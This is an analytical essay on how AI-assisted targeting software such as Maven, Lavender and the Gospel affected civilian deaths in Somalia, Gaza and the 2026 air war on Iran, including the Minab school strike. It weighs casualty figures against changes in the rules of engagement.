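Even if the software identifies targets much better than people do, the force can carry out only a limited number of extra strikes without increasing total deaths. In the worked example, halving misidentification from 10 to 5 percent lowers the harm per strike from 1.4 deaths to 1.2, so the force could carry out about 17 percent more strikes. If misidentification started at 40 percent, halving it would allow 44 percent more strikes. Eliminating it would allow 2.6 times as many, still far short of thirty times.

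## What happened in Somalia and Gaza when software helped choose targets?

Exercises and simulations can show how fast targeting software works, but Somalia and Gaza offer more direct evidence of what happens to civilians once armed forces rely on it. In Somalia, Airwars has compared American strikes in the two years before Project Maven arrived with those in the two years after. In Gaza, Israeli officers have told reporters how they used software to pick people and buildings to bomb. In both wars, leaders loosened the rules on civilian harm at around the same time, which makes the software's effect hard to isolate.

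### Somalia before and after Maven

According to Katrina Manson's book, Maven's computer vision reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase that housed US special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi (2026) used that date in *Maven's dawn* to divide Airwars's records of alleged US strikes into two periods. He wrote the analysis for Airwars and the American news outlet The Intercept, which published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures. The deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

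| Period | Alleged US strikes | Minimum civilian deaths | Deaths per strike | Strikes with reported civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before December 2017 | 64 | 25 | 0.39 | About 1 in 7 |
| Two years after | 153 | 79 | 0.52 | More than 1 in 5 |

If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the greater harm per strike for the other 19. The average strike became more dangerous, so this is neither rebound nor backfire, which both start from a gain in safety.

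The rise in harm per strike is less certain than the rise in strikes. Harm rose from about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five). With numbers this small, chance would produce a gap that large roughly a quarter of the time if the underlying risk had not changed.

The main alternative explanation is a change in the rules. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", according to The Intercept (2019). Commanders no longer had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Lower-ranking officers could approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm per strike without new software.

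Strikes had also begun to increase before Maven could have contributed much. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* lists 35 US air and drone strikes in 2017, and Maven was there for the last month of that year at most. *At Least 12 Somali Civilians* cites counts by Dave DeCamp of Antiwar.com of 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years as president, 63 in 2019, 51 in Joe Biden's four years and 96 in 2025, before the year was over. Strikes were less frequent under Biden even though the United States kept developing Maven, so the number of strikes seems to depend much more on who is president than on the software.

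The death counts are disputed too. US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, at first claimed that it had killed no civilians in more than 100 strikes since 2017. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports that Amnesty International found 14 civilian deaths in five strikes. By early 2020 the command had admitted two casualties, a woman and a child, in more than a decade of strikes and raids. The Intercept (2020) put Airwars's count at up to 6,800 percent higher. Airwars's own figures also differ. In 2025 its minimum since 2007 was 92 deaths, but the two periods in the table add up to 104. The newer analysis probably includes incidents that the earlier minimum left out.

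Nobody outside the US government knows which of the 153 strikes involved Maven, because the Pentagon keeps that information secret. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for the advocates' claim that the software reduced harm. He is right, but the figures do not show that it increased harm either. Maven could have prevented some misidentifications while the looser rules caused more deaths than it prevented.

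Manson reports that in new terrain and uncertain conditions, the detection accuracy of Maven's first models was below 30 percent, and at times below 10 percent. They may have done better in Somalia, because developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Palantir responded to Shabibi's findings with a general statement that its technology is critical to protecting civilians.

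### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The three men in the vehicle were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed two, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

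The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by NPR, the American public radio network, but never released the results.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The published accounts don't suggest that it labelled the men as fighters, so people probably inferred the threat because the vehicle was about 300 metres from a raid. Without the software, the men might have driven past unnoticed. In the previous section's formula, the software added a target and people misidentified it, so a better detection score would not have saved the men. But any commander would worry about an unknown vehicle near a raid, and in another case the same alert might save soldiers' lives.

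### The Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas killed up to 1,200 people in Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. Israel responded with one of the most intense bombing campaigns of the century. Most of what the public knows about the software used in it comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its partner Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (+972 Magazine, November 2023) drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war. All the sources were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their claims about Lavender.

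The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings to attack, including the homes of suspected fighters. Lavender, which marks people, learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and looked for similar traits in the rest of the population. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists traits that such a system could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100, and anyone above a threshold became a potential target. A third program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people and alerted an officer when they entered their homes.

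The Israeli military (IDF) rejects much of this account. In a statement to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It also said analysts must examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

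The denial of a predictive system is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science centre. He described a tool that ranked people by their similarity to known militants and said it had helped find Hamas missile commanders in May 2021.

Human checks seem to have varied by unit. Kingsley (2024), *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It found that some officers confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him discussing his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, three officers said, an entry in Lavender was enough. The IDF replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The IDF may well have required checks that some units skipped. But RUSI, a British defence think tank,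 cautions in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully test the reported claims without access to the systems.

### From 50 targets a year to 100 a day

Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the May 2021 campaign, a new unit using AI produced 100 a day. The number of targets Israel attacked grew much less, according to figures +972 Magazine collected.

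| Campaign in Gaza | Days | Targets attacked | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | About 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Israel attacked more targets per day in 2008 and 2012, before the AI unit existed, than in 2021 with its help. In 2023 the daily rate tripled, and Israel sustained it for much longer. By mid-December Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

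+972's sources said that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. The software was already producing 100 targets a day in 2021, so fast software alone did not prevent the shortage. The software may have been faster by 2023, but the IDF had also widened the definition of a target. Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the IDF had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, whereas in 2023 every member of Hamas's military wing qualified.

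Even so, the air force used up much of the prewar target bank within days. Five officers told Kingsley that many intelligence officers were then encouraged to propose a set number of targets each day. Lavender made that number easy to reach. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Another source said that when attacks slowed, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative.

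### Ninety percent accuracy and 20 seconds

According to Abraham, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior fighter, just long enough to check that the target was male.

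At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. If a tenth were errors, it wrongly marked 3,700, though nobody has published how many of them Israel attacked. The true number of errors was probably higher. A 10 percent error rate would mean that 33,300 of those marked were militants, but Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Islamic Jihad's members could make up the difference, but only if Lavender had found nearly every militant in Gaza. More likely, the error rate rose when officers lowered the threshold, or the system used a loose definition of a militant. B. said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers and civil defence workers, who help the Hamas government but pose little danger to soldiers. Another source said that the training data included civil defence workers.

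Checking the target's sex could not catch the most common error B. described, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. The experiments on automation bias tested whether people notice when software is wrong, but by these accounts the army did not ask its officers to look for errors. Training them to be more sceptical would have made little difference unless the procedure also changed.

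B. also defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. His argument is serious because grief and anger also cause errors, and nobody has published a comparable error rate for Israeli analysts working by hand.

For civilians, though, where the attack took place mattered far more than Lavender's error rate. Another officer, A., gave the example of one Hamas operative at home with ten civilians. If every strike were like that, a correct one would kill ten civilians and a mistaken one 11, because the supposed operative would also be a civilian. With a 10 percent error rate, the average would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 11 = 10.1 civilian deaths per strike. Perfect identification would reduce it only to ten. Attacking the same men when they were alone would reduce it to 0.1, even with Lavender's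 errors.

The software encouraged attacks on homes. Abraham's sources said men were easier to find at home, where surveillance could automatically link them to an address, than during military activity. Waiting until a man was alone would have meant fewer strikes and more escapes.

### Twenty civilians for a low-ranking fighter

At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the IDF's leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter. Kingsley reports that before the war, officers approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths. They sometimes accepted a risk to five civilians and rarely to ten or more. A second order, on 8 October, let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, but the leadership removed that cap two days later. Senior commanders also approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders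 that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians.

Israel attacked Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, twice. In 2014 the air force phoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on his house before destroying it, and everyone escaped, including him. On 10 October 2023 it attacked without warning and killed him and 20 members of his family. The Times reported that the weapon was a satellite-guided JDAM. The military had known who al-Najjar was for at least nine years, so it did not need Lavender to identify him.

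The casualty cut-off apparently prevented some strikes in Gaza, though it was unclear whether it did in the American campaigns. B. told Abraham that the limit for a junior fighter started at 15 and fell to five after a week, which made attacks "really difficult" because officers could no longer bomb a house with the whole family at home. The limit later rose again. He and the Times give different numbers for the first week, but he clearly describes strikes that a lower limit prevented.

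The limits were only as reliable as the estimates of how many people were inside a building. Seventeen soldiers and officials told the Times that officers routinely used a crude model, which divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate how many residents had left each one. Officers typically assumed that the same share had left each building. If 80 percent of a neighbourhood had gone, a house with 16 prewar residents would count as holding about three people. On 16 November 2023 the IDF bombed a house like this in a largely empty district while attacking what it said was a tunnel. Relatives had moved in to shelter there, and the family told the Times that 52 people were inside and at least 42 died. Senior American special operations officers had begun to warn Israel about the model that month. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise concluded that four of the military's digital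 tools used faulty data and inexact approximations.

The IDF acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said it had consistently followed the law. It cited the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and the fighters' practice of hiding among civilians. Several of +972's sources agreed that Hamas deliberately endangers civilians, but said there was no military activity in most of the homes Israel bombed.

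The rules became stricter on 5 November, when officers began to need special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat. Israel used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November, and under 2,500 a month between February and May 2024. The software was still available, so having it was not enough to keep the bombing at its early pace. But Israel was also conserving ammunition, so the stricter rules were probably not the only reason for the decline.

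### Unguided bombs in Gaza

A US intelligence assessment found that 40 to 45 percent of the munitions Israel had dropped from the air in Gaza by December 2023 were unguided. This is compatible with the IDF's statement that the clear majority of its munitions are guided. Airwars puts the guided share at about 95 percent for the coalition's air campaign against Islamic State, which included Mosul and Raqqa. If that figure is correct, Steve Ganyard, a former US fighter pilot, is wrong to say in *Amid outcry over civilian casualties in Gaza* (Seyler, 2023) that a guided share of 55 to 60 percent would be the highest in the history of urban warfare. American officials made the better point that a pilot can drop an unguided bomb quite accurately by diving or flying low, and a Pentagon official said Israel was doing so.

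Three of Abraham's sources said that the air force used only unguided bombs on the junior operatives Lavender had marked, because guided ones were expensive and scarce. Kingsley reports that by November the air force was running low on guidance kits. It would destroy a small building to kill a junior operative, but would not strike one who lived in a high-rise, because that required a guided bomb that could destroy a single floor. More guided bombs might therefore have led to more strikes, as critics of precision argue, but also to less harm at the smaller buildings.

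The size of the bombs also mattered. In the first two weeks, 90 percent of the munitions Israel dropped were 1,000- or 2,000-pound bombs. The IDF said it needed heavy bombs to reach tunnels, but two senior officials said the air force had also used them to destroy whole office towers when a smaller weapon could have killed the target.

### Counting Gaza's dead

Gaza's health ministry had counted 74,812 deaths by 5 December 2026, according to the Palestinian news agency WAFA (*Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression*, 2026). The true number is probably higher. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues surveyed 2,000 households around the turn of 2025 for *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (2026). They estimated that more than 75,000 people had died violently in the first 15 months, while officials had announced 49,000 (Ayyub, 2026). Officials had therefore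 missed about a third of these deaths, although the ministry may since have added some of them.

Israel long disputed the Gaza health ministry's figures. *Israel broadly accepts Gaza ministry death toll* (Camino Gonzalez, 2026) describes Israeli media reports from January that military officials now accepted a toll of about 70,000. A military spokesman replied that the reports "do not reflect official data", according to The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*.

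The larger dispute is over how many of the dead were civilians. Washington Examiner's *Israel accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s estimate of 70,000 Palestinians killed during war* cites an Israeli claim to have killed at least 22,000 fighters before the ceasefire of October 2025. If 22,000 of the 70,000 dead were fighters, about 69 percent were civilians. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites a figure of 83 percent from internal Israeli military data from May 2025. Spagat and colleagues found that women, children and elderly people made up 56.2 percent of violent deaths. That is roughly a minimum for the civilian share, because many of the men were civilians too.

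### The same rules without the software

Israel's air force used targeting software in two Gaza campaigns, under stricter rules in 2021 than in 2023. In 2021, about one civilian died for every eight to ten strikes. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, Israel attacked 15,000 targets, and by day 36 the reported death toll was 11,078. Israel's highest estimate of the fighters it had killed by late November was 3,000. Even if all 3,000 had died by day 36, more than 8,000 of the dead were civilians, or more than one for every two targets.

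On these rough figures, Israel attacked about three times as many targets per day as in 2021, and civilian deaths per target were four to five times as high. Daily civilian deaths rose at least thirteenfold. The increase per target could be smaller, because some people died in ground fighting rather than air strikes and some fighters' bodies may have remained in tunnels. Still, if the software's main effect was to supply more targets, it can't explain most of the rise. The looser limits, the attacks on family homes and the loss of warnings are better explanations, although Lavender made the attacks on homes practical on a large scale.

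Nobody can observe a war with the new rules and no AI. The first two weeks come closest, because the army had not yet approved the general use of Lavender's lists. According to +972 Magazine, officials in Gaza had by then counted the bodies of 1,903 children, about 1,000 women and 187 elderly men. Half of the 2,687 targets that Israel bombed in the first five days were what the IDF calls "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. The IDF said that all these attacks had a legitimate military target. +972's sources said the main purpose of striking such buildings was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. Finding a tower block does not require AI, but the army was already using the Gospel, another AI system, during these weeks.

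After that, the software probably made a larger difference. Israel had not routinely tracked junior Hamas members before the war, and officers could not have identified and located tens of thousands of them by hand in a few weeks. Without Lavender and the tracking programs, many of those men, and the families living with them, would probably have survived the early bombing. But an army under pressure to keep attacking might have bombed more towers instead, or relied more on artillery. Abraham has said AI gave Israel the results of carpet bombing with the legitimacy of a data-driven campaign. If he is right, Israel's leaders might have held back without that legitimacy. The Arab Reform Initiative argues that AI amplified existing failures rather than causing the death toll. That fits the evidence better than blaming the software or the rules alone.

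To estimate how many deaths the software added, researchers would need a file for each target showing who or what proposed it, how long someone spent checking it, how many civilians the officers expected to kill and how many people actually died. Israel has not released such files, and they may not include the actual deaths. Eleven officers told the Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed.

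## What did the 2026 air war on Iran show?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The war is the largest test so far of guided weapons combined with AI-assisted targeting. American forces reportedly carried out about 13,500 strikes, almost all with support from the Maven Smart System. In one of the first strikes, cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

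### More than 1,000 targets on the first day

According to The Economist, the two allies probably flew more attack sorties on the first day than the United States did on the first day of serious fighting in 1991 or 2003, when it flew about 1,300 each time with much larger forces. The 2026 total combines two air forces, so the United States alone may not have beaten its earlier figures. The change is clearer in the number of targets. CSIS estimates that the United States attacked more than 1,000 on the first day, or at least one every 86 seconds, whereas NATO attacked just over 900 in 78 days over Yugoslavia. Within days the American total had passed 3,000, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, boasted of "twice the air power of shock and awe of Iraq in 2003".

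Software that identifies targets faster and more precisely can't fully explain this pace, though The Economist attributes the pace largely to it. Planners of the 2003 invasion of Iraq had no such software and started with over 11,000 aim points, nearly as many as the number of American strikes on Iran. The software's clearest contribution was to reduce the staff and time needed to prepare a target list of that size.

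Much of the target list existed before the war. Israeli planners astonished their American counterparts by bringing to joint preparations a target bank listing thousands of Iranian sites and the munitions each would need. The sites included leaders' homes and headquarters, bases, missile launchers, factories and civilian infrastructure. A European general told The Economist that Israel gives its software more autonomy to generate targets than he would ever have been allowed to give it.

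Fighting continued after the first campaign. A forum post, Doc_Sarvis's *US Military Hasn't Conducted Standard Review of Intelligence Tied to Strike* (2026), includes a US Central Command statement that American forces bombed Iran for a sixth consecutive day on 16 July, hitting "dozens" of sites, including air defences and coastal surveillance posts. In September, United Nations experts were still calling on all sides to stop.

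### What the language model did

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Anthropic's model Claude ran inside Maven, but accounts of its role differ. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The Economist says only that Maven uses Claude "to some extent".

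Both accounts could be right. Claude may have searched and ranked entries that analysts or other software had already put in the database, which is roughly what language models do in Maven. In that case, it would have suggested targets but not found them. The Pentagon has not disclosed what officers asked the model or how often they changed its ranking, so outsiders cannot tell how much this influenced the campaign.

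### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which Just Security describes as a lawful military target. The school had once been inside the naval compound. A wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite images analysed by Amnesty International (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). The school was less than 100 yards from the base. Many reports call it a girls' school, but boys also had classes there, on the ground floor, with girls upstairs.

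MIDB, the official database the American military uses to develop targets, still listed the building as part of the naval base. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't linked to MIDB. Other staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

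The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old images of the site, but their age doesn't fully explain the mistake. Images from about 2019 should already have shown the wall, and an analyst noticed the changes that year.

The Defense Intelligence Agency labelled the school a target and passed the information to Central Command, according to a New York Times report cited by Gizmodo. The no-strike list and a collateral damage estimate could then do little to protect the school, because both depend on identifying the building correctly.

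US officials said the bombing of Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to Amnesty International (2026). The school closed when news of the war arrived, and staff called parents to collect their children. Many parents had half an hour or less before the missiles hit. The provincial governor put the strike at 10.45, but witnesses cited by Airwars (2026) put it at about 11.20. The later time fits better with a mother's account that a teacher phoned her at 11 and with the first social media reports, which appeared shortly after 11.30.

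One teacher was in the schoolyard with her preschool class when the first missile hit the school steps. She said the second hit the building less than a minute later. The weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, and they seem to have hit where the Americans aimed them. A United Nations fact-finding mission later rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident, so better guidance would not have saved anyone.

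### Counting the dead at Minab

Early death tolls were higher than later ones. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, but Egypt Independent gave their figures as 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total. American news organisations reported at least 165 or 175. On 9 April the local prosecutor lowered the official toll to 156: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus.

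The lower figures are more reliable. About 40 percent of the bodies could not at first be identified, so early counts could easily have included some people twice. Iran's government also had no obvious motive to understate the toll. Airwars has since matched most of the prosecutor's names with independent sources. Its October update lists at least 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The UN mission reached the same two figures, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

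### What the investigations found

At first neither attacking country accepted responsibility. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that the military knew of no Israeli strikes in the area. President Donald Trump blamed Iran and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawks, although it is not known to have any. By 11 March the Pentagon had made a preliminary finding that an American "targeting error" caused the deaths, according to Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation (WYSU, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026).

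Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official said the release was delayed because of failures that went back years and needed further study. That explanation is less convincing because, as of mid-July, military leaders had still not ordered a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to a CNN report quoted by Doc_Sarvis. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

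In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to give a release date by the 26th. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, and the Pentagon had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the nearby base.

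The UN mission published its conclusions on 14 September. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN News article, reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. Writing for an advocacy site, Anzalone (2026) quotes in *UN Report* the mission's finding that the failure to recognise the school went "beyond mere negligence". The mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the building and recklessly failed to check properly what it was, but did not say that American commanders knew they were attacking a school.

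CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, and that the mission cannot bring criminal cases. The analyst's note could matter in any future case, even if a commander never saw it, because the law also considers what attackers should have known and the military could have linked the two systems.

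### Did AI choose the school?

No published evidence shows that AI chose the school, but there is some evidence that software put it forward as a target after people had misclassified it.

In March, anonymous officials told the New York Times that AI was an "unlikely" cause and that human error probably explained the strike. Semafor's sources also blamed people rather than software, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a role, citing the investigation.

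Bloomberg's October report describes a larger role for software. As EconoTimes summarises it, people involved in the internal review said military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility. Maven then recommended the site for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site. These accounts are second-hand and anonymous, but they fit what the Los Angeles Times found about the database.

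David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his own opinion, not a finding of the investigation. He is probably right, since American procedure requires human approval, but we can't tell from this how carefully anyone checked the recommendation.

The mistake seems to have had little to do with how well Maven recognises objects. The false label was already in the records, so even perfect recognition of trucks and missile launchers would not have corrected it.

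Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with the 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 American drone strike on a car in Kabul. The comparison supports her view that the Pentagon's own failures deserve the blame, but it doesn't show that Maven made no difference. A wrong entry can stay in a database for years without doing harm if nobody uses it. Software that searches the whole database in minutes may retrieve many more old entries, including the wrong ones, than analysts building a list by hand would.

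The same software could also help catch such mistakes. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing target entries with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious ones for a person to check. At Minab, one conflicting label would have been enough to flag the target. But the comparison would help only if commanders held back each flagged target until someone had examined it.

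### Civilian deaths per strike

The Economist reported in March that almost 1,800 people had been killed in Iran, most of them civilians. Its source was HRANA, a human rights monitor in Washington. Dorsey and Moffett's figure of about 1,700 covers only civilians, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

Dividing either total by 13,500 would not give the harm per American strike, because both totals include people killed by Israel. The totals may also be incomplete. Deaths from the Iranian government's violent crackdown on protesters, which the UN mission investigated in the same report, need to be counted separately.

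It is still possible to work out a minimum. The United States was responsible for the Minab attack, which killed at least 157 people. The UN mission also blamed the United States for an attack in Lamerd, where missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes, killing 22 civilians, five of them children. The mission found grounds to believe that the weapons were PrSMs, a new American precision missile. The United States denies carrying out that strike. Even if it did, the missiles' accuracy would have done little to protect civilians from pellets designed to spread over a wide area.

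The table adds two hypothetical cases, in which American strikes caused half or all of the 1,700 civilian deaths.

| Assumption | Civilians killed by US strikes | Deaths per 1,000 US strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Minab only | 157 | 12 |
| Minab and Lamerd | 179 | 13 |
| Half of the 1,700 | 850 | 63 |
| All of the 1,700 | 1,700 | 126 |

The first row is a firm minimum if the strike total is right. The last row is a maximum only if the count of 1,700 is nearly complete. Even that maximum, about one death for every eight strikes, is close to the rate in Gaza in May 2021. It is far below the rate for American drone strikes in Pakistan under Obama, which was 800 deaths per 1,000 strikes. It is also below the rate in Gaza in the autumn of 2023, when more than one civilian died for every two targets.

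The comparison with Kosovo is less certain. NATO killed 19 to 20 civilians per 1,000 munitions there, which falls between the minimum and maximum for Iran, but the Iran figures are based on strikes, and a strike can use more than one munition. The Iran campaign could therefore have killed more or fewer civilians per weapon than NATO did 27 years earlier with mostly unguided bombs. By Dorsey and Moffett's figure, American and Israeli attacks killed more than three times as many civilians in total as NATO did in Kosovo.

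The Economist says American and Israeli targeting systems are far better than their predecessors at minimising civilian casualties per strike. This is plausible and compatible with the figures, but the figures can't show how much of the difference is due to the systems, because the choice of targets also matters. Attacks on air defences, ships and missile launchers often take place away from homes, whereas the drone strikes in Pakistan mostly targeted people in villages.

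On 8 March, Central Command blamed Iran for part of the danger to civilians, accusing its leaders of deploying weapons in built-up areas, and told civilians to stay at home. Placing weapons there does endanger the people nearby. At Minab, however, the school had stood next to the base for years, and the Americans attacked the school itself.

### Did the pace make the mistake likely?

A low average number of civilian deaths per strike can hide rare strikes that kill many people. Minab alone accounts for about 9 percent of the 1,700 civilian deaths, and the Amiriyah shelter accounted for about a tenth of the upper estimate of civilian deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. In both cases, the attackers hit the building they aimed at but had misjudged what it was being used for.

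More strikes make such disasters more likely, even if the target records are very good. If one record in 1,000 is wrong, 13 or 14 of 13,500 strikes will hit the wrong place. The death toll then depends on who is there. One disaster on the scale of Minab could kill more people than better weapons saved in hundreds of other strikes.

Critics' stronger argument is that a fast campaign raises the share of mistaken strikes because people have less time to check each target. Bloomberg's account of staff who trusted Maven too much gives this some support.

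Minab does not fit this argument well. The school was a fixed building already on record before the war, and the Americans struck it within about two hours of the start of the campaign. Central Command typically plans its air tasking orders, which assign targets to aircraft, two days ahead. Nobody had to find or identify the site that morning, so the military had time to check it. The question is whether it had assigned enough people to do so and given them a working procedure.

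Twenty analysts could spend an hour checking each of 1,000 first-day targets in 50 hours, little more than a working week, and the United States had years to prepare for a war with Iran. An hour might not be enough for every site, but it would probably have been enough to compare this site with recent satellite images.

American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind each target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it carried out vetting. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism,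 and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

The pace of the campaign may have mattered more after the first day, when crews were hunting mobile missile launchers and planners needed new targets to replace those already destroyed. Little is known about mistakes in those strikes. Investigators could identify the dead at Minab because hundreds of families knew who had been at the school that morning. A strike on a misidentified house or vehicle leaves fewer witnesses, and the military may count the people inside as fighters, as it did at Tokhar.

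## Would autonomous weapons follow the same pattern?

In Gaza, the number of officers limited the number of attacks, even when an officer spent only 20 seconds on each target. An autonomous weapon removes that limit because nobody approves each target. Cheap drones are also removing the limit set by cost. *Deadly Drones* (2025), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry bought 1.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2024. A pilot steers these small aircraft by live video, and each usually carries a grenade, mortar shell or similar charge. The number of drones the ministry bought that year was nearly seven times the number of bombs US forces dropped on Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria up to 2020.

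No army has published records of a campaign fought mainly with autonomous weapons. The closest evidence comes from Ukraine, where software steers many drones over the last stretch of flight, but people still choose most targets.

### A setting instead of an approval

The extended formula for total harm, H = T × a × [(1 − q)c + qw], still applies, but people influence it at a different point. T, the number of possible targets, is now the number that the weapons' own sensors pick out, so it grows with the number of weapons and the area they search. The share attacked, a, depends on a confidence threshold that somebody sets before launch, rather than on a commander's review of each case. Lowering that threshold raises a. It usually also raises q, the share of misidentified targets among those attacked, because the software is less sure of the added targets. Small warheads have the opposite effect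 on total harm because they lower c and w, the average number of civilians killed in a correct strike and in a mistaken one.

In the earlier invented example, five guided-bomb strikes a day killed seven civilians. Suppose the same force instead launches 1,000 autonomous drones a day, and each finds one possible target. Because the charge is small, a correct strike kills 0.02 civilians on average and a mistaken strike kills one civilian.

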